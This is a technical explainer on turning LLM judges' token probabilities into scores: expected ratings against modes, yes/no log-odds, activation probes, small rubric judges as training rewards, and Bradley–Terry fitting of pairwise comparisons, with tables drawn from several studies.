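All of this assumes that each rating is a single token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of 3.8, which a model may write as three tokens, "3", "." and "8". The probability of "3" then covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9, so it gives little information about the exact score. Allowing only whole numbers from 1 to 5 avoids this problem, but targets of 3.6 and 4.4 would both be written as 4. The paper's method keeps the single-token ratings and recovers a continuous score from their probabilities.

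A 1–10 scale can cause a more serious error, because some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0". If a judge gives 10 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating should be 9.6. Software that reads only the first token will count the 10 as a 1 and calculate 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, so the best responses will get some of the lowest scores. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this. The alternative is to calculate the probability of 10 by multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it.

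The expected rating failed for two of the judges Girrbach and colleagues tested. Prometheus did not follow the instruction to output only a number, so its token probabilities were useless. Qwen3 14B put 64% of pairs in the right order with expected ratings, compared with 74% with written ratings on the same 1–10 scale. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the gap to poorly calibrated logits, but Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so misread 10s may also have contributed. A developer should compare the expected rating with the written one on a few dozen examples before relying on it, since the two should rarely differ much.

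### What if the probabilities are not available?

Some services don't return token probabilities, but you can estimate them by asking for the rating many times. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran a G-Eval prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1 to obtain the distribution of scores. In the sky example, an average of 20 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.14 for R1 and 0.16 for R2. That is accurate enough to detect the gap of 0.85 between them, but not a gap of 0.1. The temperature should be 1, because other values change the distribution. At 0.7, R1 would get an 8 in 62% of runs instead of 55%.

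Asking the model to state the probabilities itself is cheaper, but it works badly. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* tested this on 96,800 journal articles that UK universities submitted to a national assessment in 2021. ChatGPT 4o-mini received each article's title and abstract, and in one version of the prompt it gave a percentage for each grade from one to four stars. The assessors' grades for individual articles no longer exist, so the study compared ChatGPT's scores with the average grade of each article's department.

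The stated percentages correlated much less with those averages than ordinary written grades did. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same list: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. When ChatGPT simply graded the articles that had received this list, it gave more than 90% of them three stars. The percentages seem to be a stock answer with little connection to the article.

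Averages based on the token probabilities did slightly better than ordinary written grades. They had the highest correlation of all the methods in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. But the probabilities still varied when the researchers sent the same query five times. Three stars had a probability of 0.82 in two of the replies and 0.92 in two others, although the text of all four was identical. The expected grade changed from 3.18 to 3.08.

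### Does the mean beat the mode?

According to Wang and colleagues, the G-Eval paper notes the benefits of the mean but does not compare it with the mode. They made that comparison in March 2025 with GPT-4o and three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B). The models gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. Wang and colleagues tested them on the 2,985 preference pairs of RewardBench, which cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and on 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human labelers agreed.

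Wang and colleagues gave each judge three kinds of prompt: to rate a single response, to rate two responses shown together, and to pick the better of two responses. They ran each prompt with and without written reasoning before the verdict. With four judges and five sets of pairs, this gives 120 comparisons, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of them.

The 80 comparisons with two responses in the prompt are a less clean test, because the mean and the mode also combined the two presentation orders differently there. The mean did better than the mode in 33 of the 40 comparisons that used ratings of single responses, and in 19 of the 20 in which the judge gave its rating without reasoning first. The table shows the judges' accuracy in that setting.

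| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs. The mean ordered 72% of those pairs correctly, and a tie counts as 50%, so breaking the ties added 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. Llama's modes tied on 35% of the pairs, and by the same calculation, breaking those ties added 6.7 of its 7.1 points. When the modes differed, the mean and the mode were almost equally accurate.

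The judges therefore had a weak but real preference in many of the pairs they rated as equal. By contrast, InternLM2.5's accuracy stayed near chance when a longer scale broke its ties. An expected rating can reveal a preference only if the judge's distribution already contains one.

### Would a finer scale do the same job?

Wang and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 99 with GPT-4o and Llama. Besides the mode, they reduced the distribution to a whole number using the median, the mean rounded to the nearest level, and the first percentile, which is the lowest rating left after ignoring the bottom 1% of the probability. The table gives the share of RewardBench pairs that tied when the models again rated without reasoning.

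| Readout | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama, 9 levels | Llama, 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |
| First percentile | 16% | 8% | 23% | 8% |

When the rating scale had eleven times as many levels, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied more often, and their accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. This is probably because GPT-4o tends to choose round numbers. In a version of the test with reasoning, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, and each number next to one only 0.002. With so much of the probability on multiples of 5, responses of different quality can easily have the same most probable rating.

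The spikes also make the mode unstable. If 75 and 85 are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the probabilities can move the mode by ten points but hardly affects the mean. Wang and colleagues make this argument mathematically. They assume that the judge rounds a smooth underlying distribution to whole levels. After rounding, the mode can be arbitrarily far from its true value, while the mean is off by at most one level and the median by at most half a level. The proof also assumes that the judge rounds without error, which isn't true of a judge that favors multiples of 5.

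The measurements agree with the theory. With Llama as the judge, the choice of winner changed less between the two scales when using the mean than when using the mode. The scores were 0.04 for the mean and 0.20 for the mode, where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete reversal.

The long scale did not improve the mean's accuracy either. On RewardBench, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. GPT-4o may have lost some accuracy because the service returned only the top 20 tokens. When GPT-4o gave ratings without reasoning, these tokens contained about 0.88 of the total probability on RewardBench, so the calculation left out much of the tail.

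Nine levels are enough if the probabilities are available. A finer scale is useful when the final score must be a whole number. The rounded mean on the 99-level scale was 86.5% accurate for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, close to the results for the unrounded mean.

### Penalising the risk of a bad rating

The mean treats a chance of a higher rating and an equal chance of a lower one as cancelling out. Wang and colleagues also tested scores that give more weight to the low side. Their risk-averse mean subtracts a penalty from the ordinary mean m:

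penalty = square root of the average of max(m − rating, 0)²

Only ratings below the mean add to the penalty. In the sky example, the penalty is 0.44 for R1 and 0.58 for R2, so their scores fall to 7.81 and 6.82. The gap grows from 0.85 to 1.00 because R2 has more of its probability well below its mean. The first percentile is a cruder form of the same idea. It gives R1 a 7 and R2 a 6, because the judge assigns at least 1% probability to ratings that low or lower.

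The risk-averse mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it gained 0.2 points for GPT-4o and lost 0.1 for Llama. These differences are too small to justify the extra complexity in most applications.

The first percentile made more difference among the whole-number scores. On MT-Bench with nine levels, Llama was 79.2% accurate with the first percentile, 73.9% with the median and 71.9% with the mode. A small probability of a very low rating may indicate that the judge has partly detected a mistake. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, from 81.0% with the first percentile to 80.5% with the mode.

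Two other methods compare the full rating distributions of the two responses. One calculates the probability that a rating drawn for R1 beats one drawn for R2, minus the probability of the reverse. In the sky example, this is 0.61 − 0.06, or 0.56 when calculated from the unrounded values. The other compares the distributions percentile by percentile. With nine rating levels, both methods came within half a point of the ordinary mean's accuracy, and the choice of formula matters far less than whether the probabilities are used at all.

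### Newer judges and other scales

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, repeated the comparison with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some of these, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, are much newer than Wang and colleagues' judges, which date from 2024. The models rated summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and the helpfulness of assistants' answers, using five scales that ran from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100. In most runs, the expected rating had a higher rank correlation with human scores than the mode did.

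That count excludes runs where the correlation is undefined, for example because a judge gave every text the same score. Whole-number ratings are more likely than averages to be constant, so excluding these runs probably favours the mode.

No scale was reliably the best, as each of the five came first in at least one of 30 combinations of a dataset and a judge. Liu and colleagues then tested whether labelled examples could identify the right scale. For each of 24 combinations, they chose the scale and readout that worked best on one part of the data and measured the result on another. The average rank correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for expected ratings on a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 for a fixed 1–10 scale. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257. Tuning barely improved on the fixed 1–10 scale when every combination counted equally, but its advantage was larger when combinations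 were weighted by their number of examples (0.167 against 0.100).

The results in both works come from GPT-4o and small open models. Larger judges may gain less from averaging over the possible ratings if they put nearly all their probability on one. In one example from the ChatGPT study, three stars had a probability of 0.997 and the expected grade was 2.997, so the average added nothing useful to the written grade.

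The mean also discards information. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 has an expected rating of 2, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 2. Liu and colleagues' main proposal, JudgeMoE, is meant to use this difference. A small trained network assigns each of the six judges a weight based on all their distributions for a text. JudgeMoE uses these weights to combine the distributions into one, then takes the mean.

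The network's average rank correlation with human scores over ten test settings was 0.263 when it was trained on only the modes, 0.310 on only the means, and 0.367 on both. If the mode is 8 and the mean is 7.40, for example, the judge's probabilities are skewed toward lower ratings, which neither number shows alone. Adding other summaries of the probabilities raised the correlation only to 0.378.

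The complete system reached 0.383 in its main test, compared with 0.304 for giving all six judges equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting. The improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant in those ten settings, but it was after the researchers added six more. Using a better judge helped more than better pooling. Liu and colleagues also tried the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own in four settings, where it averaged 0.571 to JudgeMoE's 0.497 and used about 30% less computation by their estimate.

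## What does the probability of "yes" capture, and what does it miss?

Asking a yes/no question removes the need to choose a rating scale. The judge reads one response and a question such as "Is this response good?", and the response's score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". This probability is a good guide to whether a response meets a standard, but a weaker guide to how far above or below the standard it is, because most values are close to 0 or 1.

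The question put to the judge has to define what counts as a good answer. Girrbach and colleagues told their judges that a good answer is relevant, helpful, safe and factually correct (or clear about its uncertainty), follows the instructions and has an appropriate tone. Each judge had to reply with exactly one token, "yes" or "no".

### Turning two probabilities into a score

The software adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and calculates one of two scores:

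yes-probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

log-odds = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Suppose that for R1, the correct explanation of why the sky is blue, a judge model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes", 0.20 to "no", and 0.10 to other words such as "The". Counting only "yes" and "no", the yes-probability is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, and the log-odds are log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25.

The yes-probability is the sigmoid of the log-odds, so the two scores rank responses in the same order. The log-odds are easier to work with when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Yes-probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. When each answer is a single token, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, which avoids rounding errors near 1.

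Some researchers, including Girrbach and colleagues, use P(yes) without dividing by the sum. Skipping this division can change the ranking, as it can with expected ratings.

Dividing by the sum has a drawback too, because it hides cases in which the judge gives little probability to either "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.07 and "no" has 0.02, the yes-probability is again 0.78. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which compares models' judgments with the share of people who consider something "covered", uses P(yes) − P(no) to account for the probability given to other responses. This difference is 0.50 for R1 and 0.05 for the judge in the example above. P(yes) + P(no) is worth recording for every response, whichever formula produces the score.

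### Which tokens count as "yes"?

A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of each answer. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", because each word can be capitalised or lower-case, with or without a space in front.

Matching only the beginning of a token is riskier. *Auditing the Judge* found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's open model Gemma 3 that such a rule would count as "no", including "not" and "November". These false matches made almost no difference there, because the judge gave those tokens very little probability. They could matter more with a prompt that allows longer answers, since a reply beginning with "Nothing is wrong" would count as a "no".

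Other answer words work the same way. *ReGround* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a passage of a paper helps to address a reviewer's comment, and ranks passages by the probability of "A" against "B". The software strips spaces from the tokens before matching them. If neither letter appears where it should in the reply, the software queries the model again, and records a failure after a fixed number of attempts. Letters have fewer spellings than "yes" and "no", but "A" can also be the first word of an ordinary sentence.

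Chen and colleagues could see only the five most probable tokens, and they used this formula to allow for missing answers:

score = max( P(yes), 1 − P(no) )

P(yes) and P(no) can't add up to more than 1, so 1 − P(no) is never smaller than P(yes), and the formula always gives 1 − P(no). Every token that doesn't mean "no" therefore counts as a "yes". If the top five tokens don't include any form of "no", the response gets a perfect score, however low the probability of "yes".

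A limit of 20 tokens is much less of a problem. *Auditing the Judge* recalculated its yes-probabilities from the top 20 tokens alone, and the measure of ranking quality changed by less than 0.0001. In the worst of six tests, neither answer was in the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 responses, so those responses got a neutral score of 0.5.

Some services return no probabilities for models that reason before answering. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In January 2026, another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did return log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but that the list was empty when the request also specified a fixed output format.

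As with ratings, asking the question many times gives an estimate when the probabilities are unavailable. Twenty answers estimate a yes-probability of 0.78 with a standard error of about 0.09, but they can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, because all twenty will usually be "yes" in both cases. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead asks for a true/false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single reply. Some versions of its prompt warn the judge against overconfidence or ask it to argue for both answers first. Because ChatGPT produced stock percentages for journal articles, it is worth checking that such stated confidences vary with the text.

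### An early comparison with written scores

In April 2023, Chen and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of these methods. They asked ChatGPT to write a score from 0 to 100 and to choose between two texts. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's token probabilities at the time, so they took the probability of "yes" from a related model, text-davinci-003. The texts were summaries, dialogues, short stories and paraphrases that people had already rated.

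According to Chen and colleagues, the written score was the best and most stable method overall, but the results were mixed. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings.

| Text and quality | Yes-probability (text-davinci-003) | Written score (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, overall | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Dialogues, overall | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Summaries, coherence | 0.57 | 0.52 |
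| Summaries, fluency | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The two columns come from different models, so they can't show which readout is better. Chen and colleagues mention this, but they also attribute the yes-probability's lower rank correlation to its narrow range of values. A narrow range cannot by itself lower a rank correlation.

The finer resolution of the yes-probability seems to have helped when people had given two stories similar ratings. For those pairs, its correlation with the human preference was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the written score. For stories that people rated very differently, the written score did better, at 0.83 compared with 0.67.

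Direct comparison did worst on the stories, with a correlation of 0.20 over all pairs, compared with 0.36 for the written score and 0.33 for the yes-probability. In its reasoning, ChatGPT often rated both stories equally poor, and when Chen and colleagues asked for the worse story instead of the better one, its choices did not always reverse. The judge was the ChatGPT of early 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how current models compare texts.

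The study also included an older model, text-davinci-001, which had no training on human feedback. Its probability of "yes" had a correlation of −0.02 with the coherence of summaries, compared with 0.57 for text-davinci-003. The method depends on the model responding to the prompt as a question.

### Better on pairs than on grades

Girrbach and colleagues used the same judges for every readout, which makes the comparison cleaner. They tested the judges on ten sets of preference pairs and seven sets of responses graded from 1 to 5. The preferences and grades came from people or GPT models. The table gives the average accuracy on pairs, with ties broken at random, and the average correlation with the grades.

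| Judge | Pairs: yes | Pairs: expected | Pairs: written | Grades: yes | Grades: expected | Grades: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76% | 80% | 74% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 80% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Selene-1 70B | 74% | 82% | 78% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 71% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 64% | 74% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
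| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 57% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The yes-probability did better than the written rating on pairs for four of the six judges, but worse on grades for all six, though only slightly for Qwen2.5.

The expected rating did better than the yes-probability on both tests for the first three judges in the table, and worse on both for the three Qwen models. The Qwen models' good results with "yes" suggest that their probabilities are not badly calibrated in general. This makes the possible problem with reading "10" as "1", described earlier, a more likely cause of their poor expected ratings.

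Girrbach and colleagues attribute the weak correlation with grades to yes-probabilities clustering near 0 and 1. They measured Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Suppose five responses with grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have yes-probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.995. The scores rank the responses correctly, but the correlation is only 0.88 because the top three scores are nearly equal. Using the log-odds raises it to 0.94.

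The yes-probability misses some of the order of the responses as well as their spacing, and converting it to log-odds cannot recover the order. In another test, GPT-5-Mini ranked the responses of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and Girrbach and colleagues measured the rank correlation between its rankings and the judges' scores. The yes-probability did worse than the expected rating for the same three judges (0.39 against 0.42 for Phi-4, 0.31 against 0.45 for Llama, and 0.35 against 0.48 for Selene).

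A likely reason is that the question only asks whether a response is good enough. A judge can assign a probability of "yes" near 1 to both a plain explanation and an excellent one, and the small difference between 0.98 and 0.99 then has little to do with which is better. R2, the ocean explanation, is an easier case because a judge that detects the error should answer "no".

The results for Selene fit this explanation. Its yes-probability and expected rating were almost equally accurate on RewardBench 2 (85% and 86%), but on a set of preferences between long answers to questions, the yes-probability was only 47% accurate, compared with 76% for the expected rating. The gap on the long answers was much smaller for some other judges, such as Llama (72% and 77%).

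### How does a probe work?

The yes/no log-odds are close to the output of a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations. In most models, a token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and a vector stored for that token. The log-odds therefore measure how far the final vector points in one fixed direction, from "no" toward "yes". Researchers can train a probe to find a more useful direction, and they can train it on earlier layers too.

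Girrbach and colleagues gave the judge a prompt to evaluate a response and recorded the internal vector z at the position where the answer would begin. A linear probe calculates

g = w · z + b

and the sigmoid of g is its estimate of the probability that the response is good. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model as it was. With a label y of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

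loss = log(1 + exp(g)) − y × g

If g is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a good response and 2.13 for a bad one, so the largest corrections come from confident mistakes.

The labels can come from preference pairs, with preferred responses marked as good and rejected ones as bad. Girrbach and colleagues also tried marking responses from strong models as good and those from weak models as bad, which requires no human judgment. A probe trained on these labels might learn to recognise the style of strong models instead of the quality of their answers. On pairs, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. In the test with 22 models, preference labels did better (0.43 against 0.33 with Phi-4), possibly because the test prompts came from the same dataset as those labels.

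The probes averaged 80% accuracy on pairs for Phi-4 and 78% for Qwen3 14B, no better than the best untrained readout for each model. They helped more with Prometheus, which didn't follow the yes/no prompt. Its yes-probability was right on only 7% of pairs, while its probe was right on 73%. The probes' average correlations with grades were only 0.40 to 0.48. Training on good/bad labels probably pushes a probe's scores toward 0 and 1 as well.

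### Finding wrong answers

Probes show a clearer advantage in *Auditing the Judge*, which labels answers to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH dataset, then judged their own solutions.

The probe in this study is a small neural network trained on the output of 32 attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that combine information from different positions in the text. The researchers picked the heads that best separated correct from incorrect answers in the training data.

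The table compares three readouts by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show the share of all wrong answers found by reviewing the lowest-scoring 5% of answers.

| Judge and data | AUROC: verdict | AUROC: yes-probability | AUROC: probe | Errors found: yes-probability | Errors found: probe |
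|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 8% | 10% |

Scoring answers by the probability of "yes" works much better than using the model's yes-or-no verdict, and it needs no training data. On GSM8K, Qwen's verdicts are only slightly better than guessing, but its probabilities rank answers well. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, yet at most two answers were exactly tied at the 5% cutoff. Small differences near 0 and 1 therefore still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

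The probe found more errors in all six tests. Its gains on MATH look small partly because Llama got 49% of the problems wrong, and reviewing 5% of the answers could find at most about 10% of those errors. The probe reached this limit, so nearly every answer it flagged was wrong.

This advantage depends on having thousands of labeled answers of the same kind. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than a probe trained on answers from the same dataset as the test. The yes-probability, which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe in five of six cases. The model's numerical precision and maximum reply length also differed between the two datasets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

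Some of what a probe detects may be superficial. Another classifier, trained on GSM8K using seven simple features of the solution, such as the number of words and digits, scored 0.77 on Llama's MATH answers, compared with 0.70 for Llama's own probability of "yes". This may be simply because harder problems have longer solutions.

Correctness is also only one part of preference. A probe that detects wrong answers would help separate R1 from R2, but it would not help choose the clearer of two correct explanations.

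### Small judges and rubrics

Probes could be especially useful with small models. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when models of up to 10 billion parameters are prompted for ratings, their answers are far from a large model's. It trains probes on the small models' activations to predict the large model's scores.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular question. For the sky question, one criterion might be that the response mentions scattering, and another that it has two sentences. R2 meets only the second. The judge considers one criterion at a time, and the response's score is the sum of the weighted results.

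The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues built two datasets. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, with two responses and an average of 7.5 criteria per question. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions with four responses each. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each response met each criterion, and treated those labels as correct.

On RaR-Science-Static, the measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A label's F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right with the share of the label's true cases that the judge found. On PointRubric, the measure was accuracy, with more weight on the essential criteria.

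| Judge | Science: verdict | Science: yes/no | Science: probe | PointRubric: verdict | PointRubric: yes/no | PointRubric: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

The 1.7B model's probe did far better on the science questions than its written verdicts or its yes/no probabilities. The gap narrowed with larger models and almost disappeared at 8B on PointRubric.

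The small model erred mainly by approving too much. Its verdicts wrongly accepted 33.7% of the criteria in the science test and wrongly rejected 4.2%. For example, one question asked about the process that releases energy in stars, and the response said only that hydrogen turns into helium by nuclear fusion. One criterion also required the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict accepted the response on this criterion, while the probe and GPT-4o rejected it.

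This fault biases the comparison against the yes-probability. Xie and colleagues counted a criterion as met whenever the log-odds were above 0, but they tuned the probe's cutoff on separate labelled data. Suppose the log-odds are usually around 4 for criteria the response meets and around 2 for those it doesn't. A cutoff of 0 would then approve everything, which limits macro-F1 to at most 0.5, while a cutoff of 3 would separate the two groups well. A macro-F1 of 0.449 therefore doesn't show that the yes-probability ranks responses badly. *Auditing the Judge* describes a model that gave poor verdicts even though its probabilities were well ordered.

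The probe also benefited from labels, which can improve written verdicts too. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's decisions raised its verdicts to 0.902 on PointRubric, above the probe's 0.875, but only to 0.708 on the science questions. Trained generative verifiers apply the same kind of training to the yes/no answer itself. A probe takes less compute to train and needs few examples. It reached 0.767 with 50 labelled science questions and 0.805 with 100.

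### The probe as a training reward

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 1,600 science questions. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 new questions.

| Source of the reward | Score from GPT-4o | 95% interval |
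|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7B probe gave the best result, but its interval overlaps widely with that of the 8B model's written verdicts. Its savings in computation are much clearer, as judging took 2.3 hours of computation with the probe and 25 hours with the written verdicts. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because judging was one part of the work.

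Although the 8B probe was the most accurate on the fixed responses, it was the least useful as a reward. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four responses from late in training, and the probe had given all 32 a reward above 0.95. GRPO relies on reward differences within a group, so rewards that are all close to 1 provide almost no training signal. Yes-probabilities might cause the same problem, but none of the training runs used them as the reward.

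The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4o's labels were used both to train the probes and as the correct answers in the tests. The tests therefore reward a probe for copying GPT-4o's mistakes and penalize a judge that disagrees with GPT-4o for good reasons. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 label a sample of responses, its macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels was 0.853, hardly above the 1.7B probe's 0.835. A 1.7B model is unlikely to judge science almost as well as GPT-5, so the probe has probably learned some tendencies specific to GPT-4o.

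Human checks give some reassurance. Members of the research team agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's decisions, weighted by importance, on a sample from PointRubric. In a blind comparison on 100 science questions, a human reviewer preferred the model trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times and the untrained model 6 times. This confirms that the training helped, but the reviewer did not compare the probe-trained model with the one trained on written verdicts.

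## Is it better to compare two responses in one prompt?

Pairwise judging produces far fewer ties than separate ratings, and strong judges often choose more accurately this way. However, it needs more calls when there are many responses, its results can contradict each other, and a confident tone influences the verdict more easily.

### What can the judge answer?

The simplest prompt forces a choice between "A" and "B". Other prompts allow a tie, usually as an option "C", or offer grades of preference such as "A is much better" and "A is slightly better". In a format Wang and colleagues call pairwise scoring, the judge rates both responses in one reply, and the difference between the ratings shows which response it prefers and by how much.

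Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two, three and five options, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with a forced choice, 73.2% when the judge could declare a tie and 70.0% with five grades. The order was the same on MT-Bench. Extra options probably add little because the probability of "A" already measures the strength of the preference.

Judges seldom declare a tie when they compare two responses in one prompt. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The models declared a tie for 2–7% of the pairs, but when they rated the responses separately, 85–93% of the pairs got identical scores.

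### From two letters to a score

With a forced choice, the next token should be "A" or "B", and the software turns their probabilities into a normalised probability and log-odds, as it does for "yes" and "no". If R1 is option A and the judge assigns 0.72 to "A", 0.18 to "B" and the rest to other words, the normalised probability that R1 is better is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, and the log-odds are log(0.72/0.18) = 1.39. These values depend partly on which response comes first, so it is best to average the results from both orders.

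Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that R1 is preferred to R2 equal the difference between their scores. A comparison therefore measures the gap between the two responses, but not whether either is good.

If the judge is consistent, the log-odds gaps between responses add up. Suppose the judge gives response A a 0.70 chance of being better than response B, and B a 0.60 chance of being better than response C. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, and their unrounded sum is 1.25. The sigmoid of 1.25 is 0.78, so the judge should give A a 0.78 chance of being better than C.

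If it gives 0.65 instead, the order of the three responses is still clear, but the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) distinguishes this "soft" inconsistency from the "hard" kind, in which the judge prefers C to A, and finds both in language models.

### Fitting scores to many comparisons

When the gaps don't add up, software can look for the scores that fit all the comparisons best. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) sets out the standard method, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. If the judge only names winners, this means minimising the same loss as for a reward model, −log sigmoid(winner's score − loser's score), added up over all the comparisons. *Who can we trust?* calls this "hard" Bradley–Terry and contrasts it with a "soft" version that uses the judge's probabilities.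 If p is the probability that response i is better than response j, the soft version minimises the sum of

−p × log sigmoid(s_i − s_j) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(s_j − s_i)

For the probabilities 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65 above, the best-fitting scores are 0.84 for A, 0.21 for B and 0 for C. We can set C's score to 0 because only the differences between scores matter. These scores imply probabilities of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.70, each about 0.05 from the judge's.

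The hard version, which records only the winner of each comparison, treats a narrow win like a decisive one. It also has no finite score for a response that wins all its comparisons, because raising that score always improves the fit. Using probabilities or adding a small penalty on large scores keeps the scores finite.

Ties can enter the formula as p = 0.5. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did this in *From Weights to Words*, where a language model compared films, wines and other options on qualities such as emotional depth. The fitted scores were consistently better than the model's direct ratings of each option.

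If every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fit ranks the responses in the same order as their win counts and changes only the spacing between scores. The fit matters more when some comparisons are missing, because it gives more credit for beating a strong response.

### When comparisons contradict each other

The fit always produces a ranking, even if the judge's preferences run in a circle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a classical check that needs only the number of wins, w, for each of the n responses:

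circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

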